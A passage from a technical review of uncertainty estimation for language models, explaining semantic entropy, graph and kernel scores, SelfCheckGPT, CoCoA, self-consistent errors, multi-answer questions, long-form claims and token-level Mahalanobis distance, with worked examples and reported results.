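Entropy is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. Ten identical answers would score 0 nats, and ten different answers would score $\log 10\approx 2.30$ nats.

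Entailment has to hold in both directions because a specific answer entails a vaguer one. "Canberra, founded in 1913" entails "Canberra", but not the other way round, so the two go into different groups. This requirement can cause errors. In one test from *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, a model gave the start of BSkyB's digital service as 1 October 1998 twice and as 1998 once. The program put the full date and the bare year in separate groups and wrongly flagged the answer. Lin and colleagues add that an NLI model's judgements need not be transitive. It may match A with B and B with C, but not A with C. Because the program compares a new answer with only one member of each group, the groups can then depend on the order of the samples.

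If the model's probabilities are available, $p(c\mid x)$ can be computed by adding up the probabilities of the different wordings in each group and rescaling the totals to sum to one. Suppose the model gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.55, "Sydney" 0.35 and "Melbourne" 0.04. After rescaling, the entropy is 0.816 rather than 0.898. To avoid penalising long wordings, Farquhar and colleagues average the log-probability over an answer's tokens instead of summing it, though they concede that this has little theoretical justification. With averaging, the totals could exceed one if they were not rescaled.

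The 2023 paper estimates the entropy differently. Its printed formula averages $-\log p(c\mid x)$ over the groups with equal weight, so a rare meaning counts as much as a common one. Kuhn and colleagues call this estimate unbiased, but it can reverse the order of three simple cases:

| Split of ten samples | Number of meanings | Semantic entropy, groups weighted by share | Equal weight for every group |
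|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 1, 1 | 3 | 0.639 | 1.609 |
| 6, 3, 1 | 3 | 0.898 | 1.339 |
| 4, 3, 3 | 3 | 1.089 | 1.108 |

In the last column, the most consistent model has the highest uncertainty score. The 2024 paper weights each group by its probability, and that version is preferable.

### The two studies behind semantic entropy

Kuhn and colleagues tested semantic entropy on OPT models with 2.7 to 30 billion parameters, using about 8,000 questions each from TriviaQA and CoQA. For the largest model, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.83 on TriviaQA and 0.77 on CoQA, compared with 0.79 and 0.66 for a simple count of the distinct meanings. On TriviaQA, the ten samples contained an average of 3.89 meanings when the model's answer was wrong and 1.89 when it was right, as the assumption predicts. On CoQA, where the prompt included the relevant passage, the averages were much closer, at 1.77 and 1.27.

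The labels were rough, since an answer counted as right if its ROUGE-L with the reference answer exceeded 0.3. On the usual F-measure, "The capital of Australia is Canberra" scores 0.29 against the reference "Canberra" and would count as wrong. The researchers also tried other matching rules, including exact matching, and report similar results.

Farquhar and colleagues extended the tests to newer models and full-sentence answers. They used six chat or instruction-tuned models from the LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The five datasets covered trivia, general knowledge, biomedicine, real Google queries and arithmetic word problems, with 400 test questions from each. They withheld the background passages because the models made too few errors to study when given them. For each question, they sampled ten answers to compute the entropy and one more, at a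 temperature of 0.1, which they checked for correctness.

Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790 over the 30 combinations of model and dataset. Entropy computed without grouping answers by meaning averaged 0.691, so the grouping added about 0.10. Asking the model whether its own answer was true gave 0.698. A logistic regression that predicted correctness from the model's final hidden state averaged 0.687, but it had only 400 training examples per dataset, which is few for a vector with thousands of coordinates. The count-based version of semantic entropy did about as well as the version that uses token probabilities, so the method also works for models that return only text.

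Farquhar and colleagues regard their figures as a lower bound on how well the method detects confabulations, because the labels also recorded consistent errors.

### Scores from a graph of similarities

Semantic entropy requires a yes-or-no decision about whether each pair of answers means the same thing. Lin and colleagues give the example of a question asking which city had Zeus as its patron god, where "Olympia" and "Greece" are neither the same answer nor entirely different ones. They treat the sampled answers as nodes of a graph, with edges weighted by similarity. Let $W$ be the matrix of similarities, with the two directions of each comparison averaged, and let $D$ be the diagonal matrix of its row sums. These sums are the nodes' degrees, and an answer with a high degree resembles many of the others.

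The degree-matrix score is the average dissimilarity over all pairs, including each answer's comparison with itself:

$$U_{\mathrm{Deg}}(x)=\frac{\mathrm{trace}(S\,I-D)}{S^2}$$

With exact matching, each "Canberra" has a degree of 6, each "Sydney" 3 and "Melbourne" 1. The degrees add up to $36+9+1=46$, and the score is $(100-46)/100=0.54$. The lexical-similarity score of 0.60 differs only because it leaves out self-comparisons. The two scores rank questions identically when they use the same similarity measure and number of samples.

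A second score uses the eigenvalues $\lambda_k$ of the normalised graph Laplacian:

$$L=I-D^{-1/2}WD^{-1/2},\qquad U_{\mathrm{EigV}}(x)=\sum_{k=1}^{S}\max(0,\,1-\lambda_k)$$

When every similarity is 0 or 1 and the matches form clean groups, each group contributes one eigenvalue of 0, and the rest are 1. The score then equals the number of groups, or meanings, which is 3 in the example. Intermediate similarities produce intermediate scores. Two answers with similarity $w$ score $2/(1+w)$, so if "Olympia" and "Greece" had a similarity of 0.5, they would count as 1.33 meanings.

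Eccentricity uses the eigenvectors that belong to the smallest eigenvalues as coordinates for the answers. It then measures how far the answers lie from their common centre. If $v_j$ is the position of answer $j$ and $\bar v$ the average position,

$$U_{\mathrm{Ecc}}(x)=\sqrt{\sum_{j=1}^{S}\lVert v_j-\bar v\rVert^2}$$

In the example, the eccentricity computed from the three eigenvectors with eigenvalue 0 is $\sqrt 2\approx 1.41$. Any other split into three exact groups gives the same value, so with exact matching, eccentricity also depends only on the number of meanings.

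Lin and colleagues tested each score by rejecting progressively more of the most uncertain answers and averaging the accuracy of those that remained. For LLaMA 13B on TriviaQA, random rejection gave 61.2% and perfect rejection 87.0%. The three graph scores, with entailment as the similarity measure, reached between 84.7% and 85.3%, compared with 80.3% for lexical similarity and 79.2% for semantic entropy. The choice of similarity measure generally mattered more than the choice among the graph scores. For Llama 2 on the same questions, however, semantic entropy did better than the degree-matrix score, with 94.0% against 93.1%.

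### Kernel language entropy and EigenScore

Nikitin, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Kernel Language Entropy*, keep the entropy but replace the groups with graded similarities. They build a similarity matrix $K$ with no negative eigenvalues, scale it so that its diagonal sums to one, and compute its von Neumann entropy, which is the ordinary entropy of its eigenvalues:

$$\mathrm{KLE}(x)=-\mathrm{Tr}(K\log K)=-\sum_i\lambda_i\log\lambda_i$$

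For the ten samples, let $K_{ij}$ be 0.1 if answers $i$ and $j$ name the same city and 0 otherwise. The nonzero eigenvalues of $K$ are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and its entropy is 0.898, the same as the count-based semantic entropy. Nikitin and colleagues prove that such a matrix exists for any grouping, so semantic entropy is a special case of their measure.

The two methods give different scores when answers partly agree. In the BSkyB case, semantic entropy treats the three answers as a two-to-one split, which gives a score of 0.64. If the full date and the bare year had a similarity of 0.8, the eigenvalues would be about 0.91 and 0.09, and kernel language entropy would be 0.30.

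The best version in the paper builds a graph from the NLI model's labels instead of using the raw similarities. Each edge weight is the sum over both directions of 1 for entailment, 0.5 for neutral and 0 for contradiction. A heat kernel, $e^{-t(D-W)}$, is then applied to the graph, so two answers can count as similar because both resemble a third. The parameter $t$ controls how far this effect spreads. The score doesn't require token probabilities.

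Nikitin and colleagues compared the methods on 60 combinations of model and dataset. For Llama 2 70B Chat, the heat-kernel version had a higher AUROC than semantic entropy on all five datasets, including 0.84 against 0.77 on TriviaQA and 0.76 against 0.62 on arithmetic word problems. But asking the same model whether its answer was true scored within 0.02 of the heat-kernel version on four of the five. For Falcon 40B on Google queries, semantic entropy scored 0.78 and the heat-kernel version 0.76, a difference smaller than the reported error of 0.03.

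EigenScore, from *INSIDE* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024), also uses eigenvalues, but computes them from the model's internal states. It represents each sampled response as a vector from those states and computes the covariance matrix of the vectors. The matrix's eigenvalues show how widely the responses spread and in how many directions. If all ten vectors were the same, every eigenvalue would be zero.

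EigenScore uses hidden states, but it is a sample-consistency score and needs no reference set, because all the vectors come from answers to the same question. It also needs no separate NLI model, but hidden states reflect wording as well as meaning, so paraphrases of a single answer may add to the spread. Chen and colleagues combine the score with a procedure that cuts off extreme activations during generation to make the model less likely to repeat an overconfident error.

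### Scoring the question or scoring the answer

All the scores described so far apply to the question, so they don't depend on which answer the user sees. Lin and colleagues call such scores "uncertainty" and call a score for one particular answer "confidence". Their degree-matrix method provides both. The confidence in an answer is its degree divided by the number of samples, which is 0.6 for "Canberra" and 0.3 for "Sydney".

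The table lists each score for the ten samples. Higher values mean more uncertainty. The calculations use exact matching, count different cities as contradictory, and use assumed model probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The last three methods are described below.

| Score | Belongs to | User sees "Canberra" | User sees "Sydney" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of meanings | question | 3 | 3 |
| Count-based semantic entropy | question | 0.898 | 0.898 |
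| One minus lexical similarity | question | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Degree matrix | question | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| One minus degree-matrix confidence | answer | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| One minus semantic density | answer | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| SelfCheckGPT with NLI | answer | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| CoCoA | answer | 0.16 | 0.49 |

The difference affects how answers to separate questions compare. Suppose the samples for another question split five to five. Its semantic entropy is 0.693, lower than that of the Australian question, so even the right answer "Canberra" ranks as more doubtful than either answer to the other question. Subtracting the degree-matrix confidence from one gives 0.40 for "Canberra", 0.50 for each of the five-to-five answers, and 0.70 for "Sydney", so "Canberra" ranks as the least doubtful. Lin and colleagues found that their answer-level scores generally predicted the correctness of individual answers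 better than question-level scores did.

The distinction matters most when the returned answer is itself a random sample, and less when the system always returns its most likely answer, because that answer usually comes from the largest group.

Qiu and Miikkulainen (2024), in *Semantic Density*, score an answer by how many probable answers lie close to it in meaning:

$$\mathrm{SD}(y\mid x)=\frac{\sum_i p(y_i\mid x)\,K(y,y_i)}{\sum_i p(y_i\mid x)}$$

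The kernel $K$ is one minus the squared distance between two answers in an idealised space of meanings. It is 1 for equivalent answers, 0.5 for unrelated ones and 0 for contradictory ones. Under the table's assumptions, "Canberra" has a density of 0.6 and "Sydney" 0.3. If the NLI model classified the cities as unrelated rather than contradictory, these densities would rise to 0.8 and 0.65.

Semantic density is not a density-based score as defined here, despite its name. Its "reference responses" are the model's own answers to the same question, so the developer needs no reference set. The method searches for probable answers that differ from each other, removes duplicates, and weights the rest using token probabilities. Qiu and Miikkulainen report better results than six earlier methods on seven models and four question-answering datasets.

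Vashurin and others introduced CoCoA in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLMs through Minimum Bayes Risk* (2025). It multiplies a probability-based score $u(y)$ by the answer's average dissimilarity to the samples:

$$U_{\mathrm{CoCoA}}(y)=u(y)\cdot\frac{1}{S}\sum_{i=1}^{S}\big(1-\mathrm{sim}(y,y_i)\big)$$

With $u=1-P(y\mid x)$, "Canberra" scores $0.4\times 0.4=0.16$ and "Sydney" scores $0.7\times 0.7=0.49$. An answer gets a high score only if the model gave it a low probability and the sampled answers differ from it.

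The choice of $u$ now affects the ranking, even though $1-P$ and $-\log P$ rank answers identically on their own. Two long answers with probabilities of $10^{-10}$ and $10^{-20}$ both have a $1-P$ of practically 1, so their CoCoA scores depend on disagreement alone. With $-\log P$, the second answer's $u$ is twice the first's.

The paper also compares the product with a sum of the same two parts. For Mistral 7B on French-to-English translation, the product had a PRR of 0.712 and the sum 0.239 when $u$ was based on MSP. With perplexity, the two were nearly equal (0.735 and 0.737). On GSM8K, switching from MSP to perplexity raised the product's PRR from 0.562 to 0.93. The benefit of multiplying therefore depends on the probability score, and choosing a suitable score can matter more than choosing between a product and a sum. CoCoA does not use hidden states, so *Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty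 Estimation Methods in Large Language Models* (2025) goes too far in calling it a strong upper bound on what such methods can achieve with all available signals.

More elaborate formulas don't necessarily provide new information. In their 2026 comparison of 46 estimators, Agnimo and colleagues found that some competitive estimators ranked responses in much the same order but required different amounts of computation.

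### Longer texts

Two biographies of the same person rarely entail each other, even if both are true, because they mention different facts. Methods for long texts therefore score one sentence or claim at a time.

Manakul and colleagues take the model's main response, draw further passages with the same prompt, and compare each sentence of the response with each passage. In the version with an NLI model, the score of sentence $r$ is the average probability that the sampled passages $y_i$ contradict it:

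$$S_{\mathrm{NLI}}(r)=\frac{1}{S}\sum_{i=1}^{S}\frac{e^{z_c}}{e^{z_e}+e^{z_c}}$$

The NLI model produces the logits $z_c$ for contradiction and $z_e$ for entailment when it compares $r$ with $y_i$. The formula ignores the neutral class, so a passage that doesn't mention the fact can score almost as if it contradicted the sentence. If the NLI model gives neutral a probability of 0.90, contradiction 0.07 and entailment 0.03, the passage contributes 0.70.

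Another version asks a language model whether each passage supports the sentence and counts "no" as 1 and "yes" as 0. A third finds the most similar sentence in each passage. A fourth generates multiple-choice questions and checks whether the passages lead to the same answers, and a fifth uses word frequencies. *SelfCheck-Eval* refines the frequency approach by pooling the counts of words with nearly the same meaning.

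Manakul and colleagues had GPT-3 write 238 Wikipedia-style passages, labelled all 1,908 sentences by hand, and found that 73% were wrong. They measured detection by the area under the precision-recall curve, on which random guessing therefore scores 73.0. GPT-3's own token probabilities scored 83.2, and the researchers report considerably higher values for SelfCheckGPT. The test's error rate is higher than in most current uses, and all the passages came from a single model.

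Vashurin and colleagues doubt that sampling can work for individual claims, because the sampled texts may diverge and leave some claims out. Farquhar and colleagues avoid this problem by sampling answers to specific questions instead of whole passages. A language model splits the text into claims and, for each one, writes questions that the claim could answer. The original model then answers each question three times. The program computes the count-based semantic entropy of these answers together with the original claim, and averages it over the claim's questions. For a biography's claim that its subject was born in Canberra, one question might be where that person was born, so every sampled answer would have to address the birthplace.

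The researchers tested the method on GPT-4 biographies of 21 people who had a Wikipedia page but little other coverage online. They labelled the 150 claims in the biographies as true or false. The method had a higher AUROC than two baselines that asked the model to judge the claim itself. However, when the system rejected more than about 20% of the claims, the remaining claims were slightly more accurate with one of those baselines.

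## When sampled answers agree on an error or differ without one

Sample-consistency scores treat disagreement as a sign of error, so they miss a wrong answer that the model repeats ten times and flag correct answers that differ from each other. *Position* therefore argues that most current methods are clustering algorithms that measure how consistent a model's answers are, not whether they are correct. How much this matters depends on how often models repeat their errors and how many questions have several correct answers.

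### Errors that a model repeats

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, define a self-consistent error as a wrong answer that the model gives in every sample. They take the model's greedy answer, draw fifteen more at a temperature of 0.5, and use an NLI model to check that all sixteen mean the same thing. If any sample differs in meaning, the error counts as inconsistent.

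Among nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, the larger ones made far fewer inconsistent errors on TriviaQA and on SciQ, a set of science questions. The number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly with model size, so these make up a larger share of the larger models' errors.

How many samples agree depends on the temperature. If a model gives one answer a probability of 0.8 and another 0.2 at a temperature of 1, lowering the temperature to 0.5 raises the first answer's probability to 0.94. All fifteen samples then give that answer 40% of the time, compared with 4% at a temperature of 1. But samples can still agree on a wrong answer at higher temperatures. In *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection*, Li, Dai and Li (2026) drew ten samples per question from Llama 3 8B on SQuAD, a question set based on Wikipedia.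 All ten samples were identical for about 12% of the wrong answers.

To see which detectors catch these errors, Tan and colleagues built pairs of test sets with equal numbers of mistakes. One set had only self-consistent errors and the other only inconsistent ones. The table shows the range of AUROCs over four models and two datasets:

| Detector | Self-consistent errors | Inconsistent errors |
|---|---|---|
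| Semantic entropy | 0.36–0.54 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Average token log-probability | 0.46–0.63 | 0.65–0.86 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.53–0.75 | 0.67–0.85 |
| Classifier on hidden states, trained on the other dataset | 0.69–0.79 | 0.86–0.92 |
| Classifier on hidden states, trained on the same dataset | 0.75–0.86 | 0.86–0.96 |

Semantic entropy did worst on self-consistent errors because their count-based entropy is zero, so they can tie with a right answer but never have higher entropy. If 20% of the right answers show some disagreement and the rest show none, the AUROC is 0.40. The classifiers did better, but they learn from answers labelled as right or wrong, and they also lost accuracy on these errors.

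The mix of self-consistent and inconsistent errors also affects comparisons between models. If the AUROCs for the two kinds of error are computed against the same correct answers, the AUROC for all errors is their average, weighted by how common each kind is. For Llama 3.1 8B on SciQ, semantic entropy scored 0.46 on self-consistent errors and 0.88 on inconsistent ones. The overall AUROC would be 0.84 if a tenth of the errors were self-consistent and 0.67 if half were. Semantic entropy may therefore do worse on a larger model that makes fewer mistakes, if a larger share of those mistakes are self-consistent.

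Self-consistent errors appear as wrong answers with zero entropy, so a developer can estimate how common they are by labelling a random sample of the zero-entropy answers in their own data. No threshold above zero can flag these errors, so if they make up 12% of all errors, the score can detect at most 88%.

### Why post-training narrows the range of answers

In pretraining, a model learns to reproduce the variety of continuations in its training text. Developers then train it further to follow instructions and give answers that people like. Many use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which raises the probability of the preferred response in a pair relative to the rejected one.

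When a model is trained on human preferences with a penalty $\beta$ for moving away from the original model, the idealised solution multiplies the odds between two answers by $e^{\Delta r/\beta}$, where $\Delta r$ is the difference in how much people like them. Suppose the original model, asked for the capital of Australia, says "Sydney" with probability 0.6 and "Canberra" with probability 0.4, and people slightly prefer the "Sydney" answers, perhaps because they sound more confident. With $\Delta r=0.3$ and $\beta=0.1$, training raises the probability of "Sydney" to 0.97. The chance that ten samples all say "Sydney" rises from 0.6% to 72%, although the model has learned nothing about Australia.

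*The Alignment Tax* (Liu, 2026), a single-author preprint, measured how often ten sampled answers to a question all fell into one group of similar answers. For Qwen3 14B, the share of such questions rose from 1.0% before post-training to 28.5% after it. In a Mistral-based series of models, the share was zero for the base model, 1.5% after supervised fine-tuning on example answers, and 4.0% after DPO. But a Llama-based model also trained with DPO reached only 0.5%, so the effect depends heavily on the training recipe.

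The rates also depend on how the program groups the answers. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, all the sampled answers fell into a single group for 40% of questions when Liu compared word pairs and 79% when he compared embeddings. Raising the temperature from 1 to 1.5 reduced the 40% only to 38%, so a developer can't expect to solve the problem by sampling more randomly. A single group doesn't necessarily indicate an error, since a model should also give consistent answers when it is right.

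Token probabilities still help a little in detecting errors when the sampled answers agree. On questions whose answers all fell into a single group, the average entropy of the model's next-token distributions had an AUROC of 0.603, while scores based on disagreement had an AUROC of 0.5 by construction. *The DECK Taxonomy* sorts errors by agreement among samples and by token-level confidence, and argues that each of the four resulting types requires a different combination of detectors.

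### Checking with a second model

A second model can help if it makes different mistakes. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5 14B made self-consistent errors. On the other 90.4%, the Llama model may have been right, given another wrong answer, or given several different ones, but any of these outcomes would reveal a disagreement between the models.

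*Uncovering Confident Failures* samples answers from a small group of models of similar size and measures how much less similar answers from different models are than answers from the same model. If one model always answers "Sydney" and another always answers "Canberra", similarity is 1 within each model and 0 between them, so the gap is 1. The method's score adds this gap to the usual measure of disagreement among a single model's answers.

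Tan and colleagues give the second model the question and the first model's answer, then train a classifier on the second model's hidden states to predict whether the answer is right. This requires no sampling from the second model. The final score is a weighted average of this classifier's output and the output of another classifier trained on the first model's hidden states. When the training and test questions came from the same dataset, the AUROC on self-consistent errors rose to between 0.81 and 0.93.

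The size of the improvement depended on the second model. For Qwen2.5 7B's answers to SciQ questions, the first model's classifier alone had an AUROC of 0.825. Adding a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model raised it to 0.836, while a Llama model of the same size raised it to 0.845 and Llama 3.1 70B raised it to 0.879. Qwen2.5 72B gave 0.869, but the best weight for the first model's classifier was then zero, so this result came entirely from the larger model. Some of the benefit may therefore come from the second model's greater knowledge and not from combining two models. Models that learned the same misconception from similar training data would still agree on it.

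### Training a model to vary its answers

Li and colleagues train the model itself to vary its wording. In their supervised version, the model learns several differently worded answers to each question, all with the same correct meaning. In their DPO version, it learns to prefer a list of varied wordings to a list of near-identical ones. Neither version rewards changing the facts, but according to the paper, the samples differed in meaning after training mainly when the model was wrong, perhaps because a model without a firm answer also changes the content when it changes the wording.

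The results for Llama 3 8B show the benefit and a possible drawback. The first three columns are AUROCs of semantic entropy, and the last is the share of TriviaQA questions the model answered correctly.

| Training | TriviaQA | SQuAD | NQ-Open | TriviaQA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.778 | 0.705 | 0.676 | 69.3% |
| Ordinary supervised fine-tuning | 0.775 | 0.720 | 0.745 | 55.5% |
| Supervised, varied wording | 0.807 | 0.749 | 0.711 | 60.8% |
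| DPO, varied wording | 0.816 | 0.759 | 0.746 | 69.5% |
| Both | 0.810 | 0.749 | 0.752 | 61.0% |

On NQ-Open, a set of real Google queries, ordinary fine-tuning improved results nearly as much as the DPO version did, so varied wording cannot explain all of the gain. On the other two datasets, the varied versions clearly outperformed ordinary fine-tuning. DPO preserved accuracy on TriviaQA, while every version with supervised training reduced it. The pattern does not hold for every model, since DPO alone slightly lowered Mistral 7B's AUROC on SQuAD, from 0.708 to 0.698.

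Li and colleagues also set a threshold that let 80% of right answers through and measured the share of errors that also passed. On NQ-Open, semantic entropy missed 33.7% of the errors before training and 19.0% after supervised training on varied wording. On SQuAD, the share fell from 30.3% to 22.4%. Only developers who can retrain their model can use this method.

### Questions with several right answers

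More variety among the samples makes errors harder to detect when the samples differ because several answers are right. *The Illusion of Certainty* (Tomov, Fuchsgruber et al., 2025) gives the example of choosing a medication for type 2 diabetes, where metformin, sulfonylureas and DPP-4 inhibitors are all plausible. A model that has learned this should vary its answers, and semantic entropy will then be high.

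Their argument compares the model's distribution over meanings, $p$, with a true distribution $p^*$ over the acceptable answers. The cross-entropy between them has two parts:

$$\mathrm{CE}(p^*,p)=H(p^*)+\mathrm{KL}(p^*\Vert p)$$

The entropy $H(p^*)$ is the aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from the question. Tomov and colleagues take the epistemic uncertainty to be the Kullback–Leibler divergence $\mathrm{KL}(p^*\Vert p)$, which measures how far the model's distribution is from the true one. If only one answer is right, $H(p^*)$ is zero and the divergence is $-\log p$ of the right answer.

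When a question has only one right answer, high entropy guarantees high divergence. For example, if the entropy is too high for any answer to have a probability above 0.5, the right answer's probability is at most 0.5, so the divergence is at least $-\log 0.5\approx 0.69$.

Low entropy gives a weaker guarantee, because the model may have concentrated its probability on a wrong answer. The model's average loss, which is the average of $-\log p$ for the right answer, limits how often this can happen. Suppose the average loss is 0.5 and the entropy is below 0.2 nats on 80% of questions. The theorem then implies that the model gives the right answer a probability of at least 0.95 on at least 79% of those low-entropy questions. If only 20% of questions have such low entropy, the guaranteed share drops to 17%. Self-consistent errors occur on the low-entropy questions outside this share.

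Even these guarantees fail when a question has several right answers. Suppose a model gives "heat", "fuel" and "oxygen" a probability of one third each, so the semantic entropy is $\log 3\approx 1.10$. The divergence is zero if the question asks for one component of the fire triangle and all three answers are equally acceptable, but it is $\log 3$ if "heat" is the only right answer. Tomov and colleagues prove that no function of $p$ alone, including any other measure of disagreement, can tell such cases apart.

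To test this, they needed the true distributions of answers to real questions. They took questions from two existing datasets, counted how often each answer appears in Wikipedia together with keywords from the question, and checked the matches with an entailment model. For a question about the fire triangle, the counts were 31 for heat, 32 for fuel and 25 for oxygen, which gives probabilities of 0.35, 0.36 and 0.29. This produced two datasets, MAQA\* with 468 questions and AmbigQA\* with 2,553.

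They then tested base and instruction-tuned versions of three models with 8 to 14 billion parameters. Their measure is similar to AUROC, but it gives the probability that, of two questions, the one with the higher uncertainty score also has the higher divergence. They used TriviaQA as the dataset with one right answer per question.

| Family and score | TriviaQA | MAQA\* | AmbigQA\* |
|---|---|---|---|
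| Consistency: semantic entropy | 0.73–0.91 | 0.52–0.59 | 0.57–0.67 |
| Consistency: MSP | 0.69–0.79 | 0.49–0.56 | 0.56–0.64 |
| Consistency: SAR, which gives relevant tokens more weight | 0.73–0.86 | 0.51–0.62 | 0.57–0.67 |
| Hidden states: linear predictor | 0.65–0.75 | 0.57–0.65 | 0.56–0.59 |
| Hidden states: small neural network | 0.69–0.80 | 0.56–0.64 | 0.61–0.62 |
| Ensemble of three models: mutual information | 0.85–0.87 | 0.50–0.51 | 0.58–0.60 |

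(Tomov and colleagues count MSP as a consistency score because it also depends only on the model's output distribution. The two hidden-state methods are predictors trained on known divergences, not density-based scores.)

Every score did much worse on MAQA\* than on TriviaQA, and many scores ranked the divergences in reverse on the questions with the most evenly spread answers. The ensemble result also gives reason for caution about using a second model as a cross-check, because three models that each favor a different right answer will disagree strongly even though none of them is wrong.

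However, the divergence doesn't measure the error rate. A model that always answers "heat" diverges widely from the Wikipedia frequencies but is always right. The table therefore doesn't show how often semantic entropy would flag a right answer. Li and colleagues used ordinary correctness labels, so their results provide some evidence on this. They attribute the weaker results of two of their models on NQ-Open to questions with several valid answers, because semantic entropy splits those answers into separate groups.

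Ambiguous wording seems to lower AUROC less than questions that inherently have several answers. *MAQA* (2024), the source of the smaller dataset, compared AUROCs on single-answer and multi-answer questions. The drop was much larger on its own world-knowledge questions than on AmbigQA, where most questions call for a single answer once their meaning is clear. A system can also resolve ambiguous wording by asking the user what they mean. If a user asks when Parliament House in Canberra opened, the system can ask whether they mean the old building (1927) or the new one (1988). Clarification wouldn't help with a question about the components of the fire triangle, because all three belong in the answer.

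Abbasi-Yadkori and others proposed iterated prompting for such cases in 2024. The system asks the question again with earlier answers included in the prompt. Seeing one right answer should have little effect on a model that has learned several, whereas a model that is guessing is more likely to follow an earlier answer. Tomov and colleagues object that models often follow misleading text in the prompt even when they have learned the right answer. In their tests, iterated prompting scored 0.53–0.60 on MAQA\* and 0.56–0.66 on AmbigQA\*, about the same as semantic entropy. Rewording the question is a related idea, but a model that has learned a misconception will probably repeat it, and a question with several right answers still has them when reworded.

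A developer can recognise this failure by reading high-entropy answers that graders marked as right. If the groups differ but are all acceptable, the entropy comes from the question allowing several answers. Careless grading hides this failure. If the answer key lists only "heat", a grader will mark "fuel" and "oxygen" as wrong, and the high entropy will look like successful error detection.

### Long answers

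Scores that compare whole texts also fail on long answers, because each sample includes a different selection of facts. In the data, most questions get the maximum score, whether the answers are accurate or not. Comparing individual claims avoids this, but the results depend on how a program splits the text into claims and checks them.

*Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild* (2025) reports that a language model splitting text into claims often leaves more than one claim in a sentence. The paper therefore adds a second round of splitting. *IUQ* (2026), which turns claims into questions for the model, gives the example "Nobuhiro was born in 1976, in Osaka, Japan." This claim contains a date and a place, and the model's confidence may be high for only one of them. The method therefore writes several questions per claim to cover the parts that the splitting missed.

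It is fairer to score a claim as the answer to a question written for it than as the answer to the user's original request, although the second method is simpler and takes fewer calls to the model. After the request "Write a biography of this person", for example, a sentence about a birthplace can have a low probability merely because the model would usually begin with something else.

*Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) compared methods of this kind on five models and two datasets. When both performance and computation matter, it recommends claim-response entailment, which checks each claim against the other sampled responses. If nine out of ten responses support a claim, its confidence score is 0.9. It also found that using claim scores to decide what to include in the final text reliably made the text more accurate. It did not compare these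 methods with ones that use token probabilities.

Developers should keep the confidence score of each claim, because averaging the scores can hide an error. Nine claims at 0.9 and one at 0.1 average 0.82, the same as ten claims at 0.82. Claim-level scoring also has the same weaknesses as agreement on short answers. If every sampled biography gives the same wrong birthplace, that claim gets full support. A true detail gets almost no support if only one sample mentions it.

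### Reasoning models

Reasoning models write a long chain of intermediate steps before their final answer. The chains rarely match, so Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, compare only the final answers. They tested three open models on 17 tasks, most of them multiple-choice. One score was the share of samples that gave the most common answer. Another was the confidence from 0 to 100 that the model stated, averaged over the samples with that answer. A third was the average of the two. The table shows AUROCs:

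| Score | Samples | Mathematics | Other sciences | Humanities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 1 | 0.713 | 0.738 | 0.685 |
| Agreement | 8 | 0.794 | 0.755 | 0.713 |
| Stated confidence | 8 | 0.814 | 0.783 | 0.726 |
| Both | 2 | 0.842 | 0.802 | 0.749 |
| Both | 8 | 0.884 | 0.820 | 0.770 |

The score combining agreement and stated confidence did better with two samples than either score alone did with eight. This is probably partly because two samples can only agree or disagree, which leaves many questions tied, and stated confidence can rank the tied questions. Agreement alone sometimes did better than stated confidence. With eight samples, it had a higher AUROC on law questions (0.668 against 0.594) and on a small set of competition mathematics problems (0.900 against 0.817).

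In a controlled comparison on one model, agreement between sampled answers was a much weaker signal of correctness with long reasoning than with short reasoning. Del and colleagues suggest that a reasoning model may consider and discard several candidates within a single chain, so less of its uncertainty shows up as differences between samples. If so, the final answers would agree, and a developer would find the rejected candidates in the reasoning text.

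A long chain of reasoning can also strengthen an error. In *Auditing Meta-Cognitive Hallucinations in Reasoning Large Language Models*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked a reasoning model about internet protocol documents, which let them check every claim. On questions with accurate premises, the model revisited earlier steps an average of 9.3 times in chains that led to wrong answers and 4.4 times in those that led to right ones. Semantic entropy was the best of the seven detectors they tested, with an AUROC of 0.85, followed by SelfCheckGPT with 0.71. The other five scored between 0.41 and 0.53. The researchers had kept only questions on which the model's answers largely agreed, so these figures may not apply to ordinary use. In some cases, even semantic entropy was lower for a wrong chain than for a right one, because the model kept returning to the same false claim and trying to repair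 it.

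## Fitting the density token by token on correct answers

Density-based scores don't depend on disagreement among samples, so they could in principle catch an error that a model repeats in every sample. But when they are computed from a single averaged vector per answer, they catch few errors of any kind. Vazhentsev and colleagues tested MD, RMD and RDE in this form on eleven datasets, and most PRRs were close to zero or negative. The scores were useful only on GSM8K, where MSP still did better. Taking the vectors from an inner layer instead of the last one didn't help.

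The researchers then changed the procedure to measure each token's distance separately, fit the density only to tokens from good answers, and train a regression model to combine the distances from all layers. The method still needs only one answer to a new question, but it also needs training answers with quality labels.

### One distance per token

For each layer $l$, a program computes a mean $\mu_l$ and a covariance $\Sigma_l$ from the hidden states of individual tokens. If a new answer $y$ has $N$ tokens with hidden states $h_{l,1},\dots,h_{l,N}$ at that layer, its average token-level Mahalanobis distance (ATMD) is

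$$\mathrm{ATMD}_l(y)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(h_{l,i}-\mu_l)^{\top}\,\Sigma_l^{-1}\,(h_{l,i}-\mu_l)$$

Averaging the token vectors first cancels deviations in opposite directions, but averaging their squared distances from the mean does not. Suppose the variance along some direction is 1, and one token lies 3 units from the mean on one side and another lies 3 units from it on the other. Their average vector is at the mean, but their average squared distance from it is 9.

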